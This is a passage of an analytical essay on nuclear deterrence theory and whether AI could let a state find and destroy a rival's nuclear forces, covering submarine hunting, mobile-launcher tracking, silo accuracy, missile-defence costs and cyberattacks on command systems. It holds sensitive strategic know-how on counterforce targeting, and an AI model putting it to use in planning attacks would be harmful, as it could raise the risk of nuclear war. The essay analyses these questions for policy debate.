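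Conquering a nuclear-armed state becomes more dangerous as the attacker gets closer to succeeding. A state that is losing a province may accept the loss, but one that is about to lose everything has little reason to hold its weapons back. An aggressor can therefore hope only for small gains, which are rarely worth the risk of a large war. Waltz concluded that nobody can demand the unconditional surrender of a nuclear power. Deterrence also removes a common motive for conquest, because a country that relies on retaliation does not need extra territory as a buffer.

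Brodie also inferred that only troops on the ground could reliably stop a country from retaliating, because thousands of tons of bombs had failed to put Germany's V-1 and V-2 launching sites out of action. The troops would have to land all over the country at once, after preparations that would be hard to hide.

Brodie and Waltz disagreed about how far the bomb protects weak countries. In 1946 Brodie thought a small state was highly unlikely to dare threaten a powerful neighbour that could quickly overrun it, since the neighbour could threaten harsh treatment under occupation. Waltz thought weak states made the most believable threats, because a country that could lose everything in a short conventional war might well use its weapons.

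### Contests of resolve

If both sides can retaliate, neither can settle a dispute by using its full strength. Disputes still arise, and one side usually gives way. Schelling explained them as contests in risk-taking. A threat of deliberate all-out war is hard to believe, but a government can take a step, such as mobilising troops or stopping ships at sea, that raises the chance of a war neither side wants. Its opponent must accept the added risk, take a step of its own, or back down. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The side willing to run the greater risk wins, and it may be the weaker side.

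The strategist Glenn Snyder coined the phrase "balance of resolve" for this. Waltz expected it to usually favour the defender, since a country normally values its own territory more than an attacker values taking part of it. When Hungarians rebelled against Soviet control in 1956, the American secretary of state assured Moscow that the United States would not interfere. But the United States could fight for years in Vietnam because neither superpower had a vital interest there. A nuclear threat is also hard to believe when a state makes it to defend territory it does not clearly own. Waltz cited another scholar's view that Israel would hardly commit national suicide to keep Hebron.

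Robert Jervis argued in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that the superpowers were cautious because seeking too much raised the probability of total destruction. He accepted that war could still come through loss of control, or if leaders thought not fighting would be worse. Brodie, quoted in a Virginia Quarterly Review article, went further and held that deterrence works well partly because of "the lurking fear" that it might fail in a great crisis.

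*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a National Interest review of Waltz's later work, questions whether such a world would be calm. Waltz's account needs an attacker, whom the weapons deter, and a defender, whom they protect. In 1939, however, Hitler and Britain each hoped to make the other back down over Poland. Two nuclear powers in that position might both stand firm, each convinced that the other would back down, and a system that rewards resolve may end up rewarding recklessness. The review also notes that Soviet foreign policy became harsher soon after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, whereas Waltz expected the bomb to make its owners more careful.

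This is a good objection to Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons make crises safer. It weakens his claim about conquest less, because even in the worst crises, over Berlin and Cuba, neither superpower seized anything the other considered vital.

### How secure the conditions were

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence does not follow automatically when both sides have nuclear weapons. He had studied the safety of American bombers at RAND, a research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, each on its own missile, and the Americans had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter calculated that even if those bombers stood in ten separate shelters, strong enough to survive any bomb unless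 they were inside its crater, the chance of even one bomber surviving would be about one in a million.

The result is not that surprising, because ten thousand missiles allow a thousand for each shelter. If each missile succeeds or fails independently, a 1 or 2 per cent chance of destroying its target is enough.

Surviving the attack was one of six hurdles Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force also had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, carry enough fuel to reach the enemy, get past air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. He also disputed the argument that uncertainty deters. The United States might not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how accurate they were, but Soviet planners did, and they could choose when to attack.

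Brodie replied that missiles in silos and on submarines had soon made the problem of vulnerable bombers obsolete. He also denied that the balance had ever been delicate, arguing that leaders do not take huge risks without much stronger motives than Wohlstetter had suggested. Waltz similarly argued that attacking a country that could retaliate would not save a Soviet government whose empire was collapsing, which was Wohlstetter's example of a government with a motive to strike first.

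These are good reasons to think a surprise attack was improbable, but survivability was still not easy to achieve. The United States had to build the silos and submarines, and Brodie reported that American missiles later became accurate to well under 300 yards after flying some 4,000 miles, which began to put silos at risk.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubted that military organisations could be relied on to meet the first three conditions. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his 1995 debate with Waltz, he argued that officers are unusually attracted to preventive war, that armed forces left to themselves may not build weapons that could survive an attack, and that no large organisation can rule out accidents. UN inspectors found, for example, that the bomb Iraq was designing before 1991 might have exploded if it fell off a desk.

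A case in Brodie's later essay closely fits Sagan's argument. Wohlstetter's team at RAND concluded that concrete shelters were the most cost-effective way to protect bombers from surprise attack. The Air Force rejected them, comparing them to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the Germans bypassed in 1940. It preferred keeping bombers in the air to sheltering them, and according to Brodie, its first choice was to hit the enemy before its aircraft took off.

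Waltz answered that every nuclear state had so far kept control of its weapons, even when its arsenal was new and crude. The reviewer in The National Interest thought that Sagan had conceded a great deal, since his objections imply that well-run nuclear forces would keep the peace. But Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) pointed out that a single disaster would vindicate Sagan, whereas Waltz's prediction must hold in every crisis. The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence for Waltz than it seems, because even if the risk had been 1 per cent in every year since the first Soviet test, there would have been a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

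More recent critics point to what the superpowers did after both had secure nuclear arsenals. If superiority were worthless, the two countries should have stopped competing for it, but the United States put multiple warheads on more than half of its Minuteman missiles and on three-quarters of its missile submarines. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive covering the possibility of a limited and perhaps prolonged nuclear war, and some Soviet military leaders publicly discussed winning a nuclear war.

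Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American officials in the 1970s believed they could shift the nuclear balance and used arms control to steer the competition towards technologies in which the United States led. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that a stalemate can be hard to reach and that a determined rival may be able to reverse it.

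Waltz had already offered a partial answer. He wrote that military planners prepare options no president would use, and that a government may foolishly spend more than it needs. He also accepted that a nuclear arms race makes sense if a first-strike capability is within reach. The dispute is therefore about whether such a capability was ever within reach. If American planners had good reason to think they might destroy most Soviet submarines and silos, their spending was rational and the stalemate was less secure than Waltz believed; otherwise, the spending was mostly waste.

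Some of the evidence that critics cite predates the stalemate of 1963, so it bears less on this question. President Eisenhower said privately that a war in Europe would mean using everything the United States had. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a reassessment of Jervis's work, Francis Gavin describes Kennedy considering whether to mobilise more nuclear and conventional forces over Berlin in July 1961. The United States still had a large nuclear lead then, so both presidents were acting before all six conditions held.

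John Mueller, another political scientist, argues that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the stability of the postwar world, because the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' general satisfaction with its outcome would have prevented a third world war anyway. If he is right, a technology that broke the six conditions would remove less protection than Waltz's argument implies. His account is less reassuring about a state that is dissatisfied with its position and has found a safe way to attack.

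### What would break each condition

Breaking the first or fourth condition could let a state seeking dominance fight and win a war. Breaking the second, third or fifth would mainly make war more likely, through haste, accident or misjudgement, without making it any less ruinous.

1. *Survival of the force.* Sensors that track hidden and moving launchers, together with weapons that can hit all of them before the owner responds, would break this condition. So would a means of permanently cutting the links between leaders and their forces, since a missile that never receives an order does not retaliate.
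2. *No need to fire early.* Weapons that arrive almost without warning could persuade a government that it must launch at the first alarm. So could surveillance good enough to make it doubt its hiding places, even if its forces would in fact survive.
3. *Control over the weapons.* An intruder's ability to forge a launch order or a convincing warning of attack would break this condition, as would an automatic launch system that people could not reliably stop.
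4. *Weapons that do not fight their like.* The technology Waltz named is missile defence. To matter against a large arsenal, it would have to stop nearly every warhead and cost less to expand than the warheads and decoys needed to defeat it.
5. *Foreseeable damage.* A secret defence, or a secret method of disabling an enemy's missiles, would make the damage hard to estimate. Its owner might attack with too much confidence, and the rival might stand firm in a crisis without knowing that its own weapons no longer worked.
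6. *Ruin as the price of large gains.* A state could get round this condition with a technology that let it gain a great deal without ever giving its rival a moment at which retaliation seemed worthwhile. The gains might come through growth, through influence over the rival's decisions, or through many small losses that the rival could not confidently trace to anyone.

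## Finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces

The most direct way to end mutual vulnerability is to find all of a rival's nuclear weapons and destroy them before the rival can fire. Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time:

1. *Prevent launch on warning.* Many nuclear states are prepared to fire while enemy missiles are still in the air, so the attack must arrive too fast for that or disrupt the warning.
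2. *Find and sink the missile submarines.* The attacker must know where every one of them is and destroy them all within minutes.
3. *Find and destroy the mobile launchers.* These are easy to destroy once an attacker has their current position.
4. *Destroy the silos.* An attacker knows where they are, but each one takes almost a direct hit.
5. *Intercept the missiles that survive.* A better defence allows a less thorough strike.
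6. *Overcome the nuclear taboo.* Leaders have been very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and they expected fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people.

Pimpale thinks these tasks are physically possible but have been too expensive at the scale required. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth.

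Finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces is much harder if the rival expects an attack. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers on airfields, and most of their submarines in port. Pimpale's longer technical study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, therefore considers a surprise peacetime attack the most feasible kind, since the attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea. In a crisis the launchers disperse and more submarines sail, so a worried government can make the attacker's task much harder by raising its everyday level of alert.

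Some scholars thought the balance was shifting towards the attacker well before AI entered the debate. In a 2006 article, Lieber and Press counted 799 targets that the United States would have to hit in Russia, including silos, garrisons and airfields, and calculated that this would take 2,890 warheads. They assumed that Russia was at a low level of alert, and its forces were then in poor condition. States have protected their weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), also by Lieber and Press, argues that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective and better remote sensing has made hiding less effective.

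### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. The ocean is noisy, and increased shipping is making it noisier. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. American missile submarines spread out over tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home in "bastions", such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where their ships, aircraft and mines can threaten anything searching for the submarines.

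The US Navy was once good at finding Soviet missile submarines. In the late 1960s and 1970s these carried short-range missiles, so many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. American microphones on the seabed there picked up their sound, which can travel hundreds of miles through a deep layer of the ocean. Aircraft and attack submarines then located them more precisely. In the 1980s, when longer-range missiles allowed the Soviet Union to keep its submarines in defended waters near home, the US Navy used microphones towed behind ships and tapped Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

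Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that, according to research by Austin Long and Brendan Green, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them, which gave the United States an advantage at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. Winter-Levy thinks this advantage never gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had silos and mobile launchers. The case is good evidence that a technological lead can expose submarines for years, but an attacker that found them would still have to destroy them and the rival's land-based missiles.

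The United States has probably lost the ability to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. A retired naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun, and analysts generally consider those submarines noisier, and so easier to find, than Russian ones. The navy also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

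Stefanick calculates how long a search would take if the navy had not followed the submarines from port. He imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines, each of which is known to be in a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres. Two attack submarines search each area at 10 kilometres an hour and detect anything within 10 kilometres on either side. Each pair sweeps 400 square kilometres an hour, so it needs about 63 days to cover its area once.

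That would be enough to find a stationary target, but a moving one can enter water the hunters have already searched. The probability of having found it after *t* days is therefore roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63). After 180 days this is about 95 per cent, so the chance of having found all five is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent. These figures overstate the hunters' chances, because Stefanick assumes that they never follow a false alarm and that nobody tries to stop them.

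A country with a large AI lead might search with far more vehicles. Search time falls in proportion to their number, so a thousand underwater drones as capable as the ten submarines would do in less than two days what the submarines did in 180. Drones that good would be very hard to build, because a small drone has to carry its sensors close to its noisy machinery and its fuel runs out quickly. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take about 12 days.

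Drones following a submarine would therefore have to work in relays. Stefanick assumes that they could signal each other over about 10 kilometres, so one would have to wait every 10 kilometres across the patrol area. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones on station, plus many more in transit or under repair.

Pimpale expects AI to make drones much better at steering themselves, and suggests that small nuclear power sources could solve the fuel problem. Cheaper manufacturing would also make it easier to build enough drones, but it wouldn't make them quieter. Stefanick thinks the submarine would probably notice even a 10-kilometre signal. He also thinks a nuclear-powered drone would need so much soundproofing that it would be nearly as big and expensive as an attack submarine.

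Satellites could search the whole ocean without needing a submarine's rough location first. Radar satellites might detect the faint pattern that a submarine's wake makes on the surface, and Pimpale proposes combining them with satellites that shine lasers into the water and can detect submarines down to about 200 metres. But Stefanick finds no evidence that radar can reliably detect a submarine moving slowly at depth, which is how missile submarines patrol. Lasers do not work through cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait, for example, 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time.

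Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. Waiting has limited value, though, because the sky has to be clear over every submarine at once. If each of five submarines independently had a one-in-three chance of being under clear sky, all five would be exposed only about once in 243 attempts.

A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor a thousand times more sensitive can therefore detect the submarine from only ten times as far away.

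Many people hope that AI could find submarines by combining weak signals from all of these sensors, but false alarms may limit this approach. A sensor set to miss fewer submarines raises more false alarms. Tracking software joins successive detections into a path, and with too many false alarms it joins unrelated detections and loses the real target. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, beyond a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. This limit comes from the sensors and the noise, so a superintelligence would have to invent better sensors to overcome it.

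The defender can use the same technology. Seabed sensors and drones can find an intruding attack submarine, and a missile submarine can lead its pursuer past them. If the defender's sensors find the intruder at three times the rate at which the intruder finds its target, the defender will succeed first about three times out of four. Decoys are also simple to make, since an underwater loudspeaker can play a recording of a real submarine. A Russian design bureau has advertised a drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 kilometres.

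Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years. But he assumes that sensors and software will improve at a similar pace in the United States, China and Russia. A large AI lead would make this assumption false, although it would not affect his arguments about noise, depth and cloud.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven even with very advanced AI. He infers that there could be a window of vulnerability. But a defender could deploy decoys and change its patrols much sooner than it could build new submarines.

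### Mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are much easier to see than submarines. Pimpale thinks a state could already build a satellite network that follows trucks continuously across an entire country. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028.

Mobile launchers survive largely by moving while unobserved. Radar satellites currently pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position by the next pass, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. With a pass every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 80 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow it further, but the launcher also keeps moving while the attacker's missile is in flight.

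In most unclassified models, the attacker destroys a launcher by bombarding the whole area where it might be with nuclear warheads, so the size of that area matters. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could greatly shrink the area by sorting through satellite images and intercepted signals that human analysts don't have time to examine.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin concluded that the American arsenal was so large that China's DF-31 launchers were not guaranteed to survive a nuclear attack. However, he doubted that a proposed American radar satellite system could track them persistently.

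Thomas MacDonald, formerly of the Carnegie Endowment and now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, examined countermeasures to satellite tracking in *Tracking mobile missiles* (2025). Missile crews can shelter whenever a satellite passes, or drive through mountain valleys where the terrain blocks radar viewing from the side. They can cover roads with metal netting that blocks radar, jam the satellites, or send out decoy trucks. In a crisis, their government could also attack the satellites, though this would be much more provocative. Pimpale, who draws on MacDonald's work, estimates that a defender could adopt most of the simpler measures within a few months.

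Pimpale expects each side to keep responding to the other. Cameras can see through bare netting, so the defender adds opaque cloth. The attacker then launches satellites that detect exhaust gas leaking from the covered roads, and the defender seals and ventilates them or switches to electric launchers. The defender now has an expensive fixed shelter system, much like those the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile in the 1980s. Pimpale regards this as a partial success for the attacker because the launchers are no longer cheap and easy to disperse. But if enough missiles survive to retaliate, the defender still has its deterrent, at a higher cost.

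Recent wars provide some evidence about how exposed such forces are. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Israel's 2025 attack on Iran significantly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and that Ukraine has struck Russian strategic bombers. Israel used intelligence and conventional weapons, so a state does not need advanced AI or nuclear warheads to destroy launchers. But Iran still fired many missiles at Israel during the war, which an attacker could not accept if each one could destroy a city.

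### Silos

More accurate missiles have weakened the protection that silos get from being hardened and numerous. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius within which half of the warheads land. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the error gives a warhead about an eighth as powerful the same chance of destroying the silo.

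According to figures Pimpale takes from Lieber and Press's 2017 article, several countries had short- and medium-range missiles with an error of 50 metres. With that accuracy, a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo. With an error of 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. No intercontinental missile had achieved even 50-metre accuracy, but Pimpale thinks AI could improve guidance considerably, since much of the work is signal processing and software.

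Smaller warheads would make a strike less deadly. A warhead has to explode near the ground to destroy a silo, and this throws up radioactive dust. A 1986 study of half-megaton strikes on American silos estimated 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the explosions and 2.2 million to 14.9 million from fallout. Pimpale estimates that strikes with 0.3-kiloton warheads might kill only tens of thousands, a toll he considers within the range of wars that governments are willing to start.

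That removes one obstacle, but the death toll is not the only reason for the taboo. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, partly because its leaders did not want to be seen as the aggressor.

Speed matters more than accuracy if the defender is ready to fire on warning of an attack. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but one fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast can cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes. Lieber and Press doubted that Russian leaders could assess an attack and order a response in less than 15 minutes.

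Russia and China have both said that they may launch on warning, whereas an American official said in 1997 that US policy was to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions before launching. A defender can also build more silos, so that an attacker needs more warheads. But CSIS warns that China's emphasis on silos leaves its forces more vulnerable to a disarming strike than their number suggests. AI makes less difference against silos than at sea, because an attacker already knows where the silos are.

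### Hiders against finders

The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could help those hiding weapons as much as those looking for them. In 2019 he and Marjory Blumenthal suggested that deception might be AI's "killer app" in warfare. Systems that generate convincing fake data could imitate radio traffic or the sound of a submarine. Drawing on Geist's work, Lalwani said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state cannot be certain it has found every weapon unless it is also certain it has seen through every deception. But Stefanick expects AI to improve decoys rather than revolutionise them, because a simple recording already works quite well.

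Geist's argument is weaker if the defender's AI is years behind, since a better system might recognise fakes made by a worse one. It is strongest when the information that would tell a fake from a real weapon never reaches the sensor. For instance, shallow water filters out the high-frequency sounds that would distinguish a submarine from a recording, and opaque cloth hides the type of truck underneath. Geist also suggests that some search problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, although Winter-Levy was unsure about this.

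Pimpale and the two sceptics, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Pimpale accepts that no country can now find all of another's submarines, and Winter-Levy accepts that temporary windows of vulnerability may open. They disagree mainly about ocean physics, cost, and how quickly a defender would respond.

On the physics, Pimpale thinks a combination of imperfect sensors could make submarines detectable enough to attack, while Winter-Levy expects detection to remain probabilistic. A navy could test this by hunting for its own submarines at their normal depth and speed, and counting the false alarms as well as the detections. The results would almost certainly be secret, but navies' purchases offer more public evidence. The US Navy has made its next class of missile submarine its top construction priority since 2013, which suggests that it does not expect submarines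 to become easy to find soon, though militaries can also continue large programmes out of habit.

Pimpale's argument requires satellites, drones and interceptors to become much cheaper for the leading country while silos, shelters and decoys stay just as expensive for its rival. The prices that leading AI countries pay for satellites and underwater drones over the next few years would be good evidence of whether this is happening. Pimpale concedes that mass production may be hard to automate, because much of the knowledge involved is never written down. He expected AI to complete multi-day programming tasks in the early 2030s, but AI agents are already approaching that level, so software that analyses sensor data may improve well before the sensors become cheap.

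The defender's speed matters most if the attacker's progress is hard to see. The defender would notice thousands of new satellites or drones, but Winter-Levy pointed out that it might not notice a sudden improvement in how the attacker analyses data it already collects. It might then not realise that it needed to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani still think the odds favour the defender, because many countermeasures are simple and any nuclear state treats protecting its nuclear forces as a top priority. Pimpale thinks a country with better AI would find ways around countermeasures faster than its rival could devise new ones, and could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

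The Soviet Union's slow response to American submarine tracking supports Pimpale's side of this argument. China's recent behaviour supports the sceptics. By Pentagon estimates, its arsenal nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, and it has invested heavily in early warning. The American satellites due from 2028 will be a further test. If Russia and China respond within months by covering roads, deploying decoys and sending launchers on patrol in peacetime, the sceptics' confidence in defenders will look justified. If they take several years, a country with a large AI lead might be able to exploit the delay.

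## Stopping retaliation with missile defence or attacks on command systems

An attacker that missed some of its rival's weapons might still escape serious retaliation. It could shoot down the surviving missiles in flight or keep the rival's leaders from ordering a launch in time. For example, an attacker whose defences could stop ten missiles could leave ten intact and still avoid being hit.

The state that strikes first needs missile defence to stop the missiles its victim fires in retaliation.

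### Why missiles are hard to stop

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that missile defences must detect a launch, track what may be hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them with interceptors, all within the half-hour or so that the missiles are in flight. American defences would probably stop a single long-range missile, but their success rate would fall sharply against many at once. Israel's Iron Dome's task is much easier, because it protects small areas from small, short-range rockets.

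A missile defence must be almost perfect to stop a large salvo, meaning many missiles fired together. If it had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of stopping all of ten warheads and almost no chance of stopping all of a hundred.

The retaliator can also release decoys. In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a balloon travels alongside a warhead, and its makers can give it a similar radar and heat signature. Winter-Levy said that extra decoys are often much cheaper than extra interceptors. Machine learning might get better at telling decoys from warheads, but it needs reliable data on what the decoys look like. Rivals have good reason to hide that data and could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

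Interceptors stationed in orbit could avoid decoys by hitting a missile in its first few minutes, while its engines are still burning and before it has released anything. But satellites in low orbit circle the earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment most are too far from the launch site to intercept a missile. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) identifies burn time as a key factor in how many interceptors a state needs, because only satellites that are already close can reach a missile that burns out quickly. *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an American Physical Society estimate that stopping one older missile could take hundreds of orbiting interceptors, and one modern solid-fuelled missile at least 1,600. A retaliator can therefore weaken such a shield by switching to faster-burning missiles.

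### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. Pimpale gives the example of a retaliator that can build another missile for $1 million and a rival that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The rival then spends $10 for every $1 the retaliator spends, so the retaliator can defeat the missile defence by building more missiles, even with a much smaller economy. If the interceptor cost only $100,000, the rival would spend 10 cents for every dollar, and the retaliator would fall further behind with each missile it built.

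Moving from the first case to the second would require the price of interceptors to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts a fall of only about tenfold. A tenfold fall would cut the price of an interceptor to $1 million and bring the ratio to one. At that ratio, the richer state could win the competition only by outspending its rival.

Pimpale expects costs to fall because aerospace companies spend much of their money on office work. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which launch satellites, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending and is mostly engineering labour. Finance, legal work, contracts and other administration take another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on producing what the companies sell, including welding, assembly, materials and more engineering.

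Given these shares, if AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would still be 31 to 51 per cent of their present level, a twofold or threefold saving. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by 70 to 80 per cent.

Pimpale argues that it could fall a long way, because the price of components also includes a great deal of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over few units. The price of defence products also covers security paperwork and staff with clearances. A large saving is therefore plausible for specialised equipment built in small numbers. But a shield needs thousands of identical interceptors, and mass production would spread the design costs over many units even without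 AI, so AI would save less.

The example also assumes that the retaliator's costs stay the same, but a retaliator whose AI was only slightly behind would soon build cheaper missiles and decoys of its own.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the American programme that comes closest to such a shield. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 to defend against all kinds of missile attacks, including those from Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly able to do this would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space-based interceptors accounting for 60 per cent of that.

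The CBO's design has 7,800 of these interceptors, but they could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Payload, a space industry publication, reports that each satellite would cost $22 million on average and that the whole set would need replacing every five years. One set would therefore cost about $172 billion, and four sets over 20 years would cost nearly $690 billion. The CBO assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, a small fraction of the price in the early 2020s, so its estimate already includes some of the savings that Pimpale expects.

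The CBO expected Golden Dome to handle an attack by North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, but expected a full-scale attack by Russia or China to overwhelm it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion over ten years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has said that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of its design, although the Pentagon refused the Congressional Budget Office's requests for briefings. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the first public details, which Guetlein gave in September 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing defences to protect against attacks by smaller hostile states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack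 on a country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, will rely on newer technology such as lasers.

These plans help to explain the gap between the two estimates, because the first stage is much less ambitious than the president's order. The first stage would protect American leaders from a surprise attack, which would make American retaliation more certain. The more ambitious shield would make Russian or Chinese retaliation less certain, and planners in those countries cannot be sure that the programme will stop at the first stage.

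The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Guetlein told lawmakers that the interceptors would not go into production if they were unaffordable, according to Defense One (2026). Without them, the CBO's cost estimate falls to $448 billion.

Funding is also uncertain. The administration asked Congress for about $17 billion for Golden Dome in 2027 through a special one-off spending bill, which the Senate majority leader said in September was unlikely to pass. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft defence bill, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, offered $9.4 billion from the regular budget instead. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported the committee's warning that relying on one-off bills threatens the programme's success.

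### What it would take for a shield to pay

The CBO's figures allow a rough test of Pimpale's argument. If $720 billion buys the ability to engage ten missiles at once, defending against each additional missile in a salvo costs about $72 billion. Suppose a long-range missile costs the retaliator $100 million, including its launcher and upkeep. If the first strike destroys nine of every ten missiles, the retaliator has to build ten, for $1 billion, to add one to the salvo.

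| Case | Owner's cost per missile engaged | Retaliator's cost per surviving missile | Owner's spending per $1 spent by the retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's estimate, no first strike | $72 billion | $100 million | $720 |
| Interceptors ten times cheaper | $7.2 billion | $100 million | $72 |
| Ten times cheaper, and the strike destroys 90 per cent | $7.2 billion | $1 billion | $7.20 |
| Ten times cheaper, and the strike destroys 99 per cent | $7.2 billion | $10 billion | $0.72 |

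On these assumptions, even with Pimpale's full tenfold saving, the shield favours its owner only after a strike that has destroyed nearly 99 per cent of the rival's missiles, so it could make an almost perfect strike safer but could not make up for a mediocre one. A Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles, so one submarine that escaped could fire more than the CBO's space layer can engage. Lasers that fired repeatedly might improve the ratio, since each could engage several missiles, and a superintelligence might find something better. Stein and colleagues expect the competition to favour missiles over defences, because they think Russia and China could easily adopt highly effective countermeasures.

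Winter-Levy said most experts think the competition between missiles and missile defences strongly favours the side firing the missiles. That side can launch from unexpected directions, use hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight, or attack the defences themselves. Defences also take years to build, so the rival would have time to respond. Winter-Levy recommended a paper on this competition by the physicist Laura Grego.

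A state could also retaliate without ballistic missiles. Russia is developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal target. Winter-Levy added that a state might release underwater vehicles from submarines near important ports, or smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled in the weapons it used to attack Russian airfields. Placing nuclear bombs in a rival's cities in peacetime would be extremely dangerous, since their discovery could start the war they were meant to deter. But a state that saw its missiles becoming useless might consider it, and defences that hit missiles as they rise would not stop these bombs.

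### Attacks on command systems

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network leaders use to learn of an attack, decide what to do and send the order. Lalwani said that the American network has more than 150 systems. Some provide warning, such as satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground-based radars, and detectors that confirm nuclear explosions. Leaders assess this information and consult each other using fixed and mobile command centres, then send their decision to the forces over communications links on the ground and in space.

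Physical attack could destroy some of this network but probably not all of it. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Better AI would not help much against them, because the difficulty is destroying them, not finding them. The curvature of the earth limits the range of ground-based radar, so airborne command posts can stay beyond that range. But AI might make these aircraft, mobile command posts and warning satellites easier to target.

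Winter-Levy considered cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, and also the hardest to assess. To disable a network completely, an attacker would have to defeat systems that use different frequencies and software, and some of these systems may not be digital. All of them would have to fail at once and stay down until the attack was over. Delaying a response is much easier, because the attacker only has to create enough doubt or disruption that officials spend time checking.

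Pimpale similarly thinks that an attacker is unlikely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but that AI could find vulnerabilities the attacker might use to confuse the system, slow it down, or make its users trust it less. He cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that has found flaws in software.

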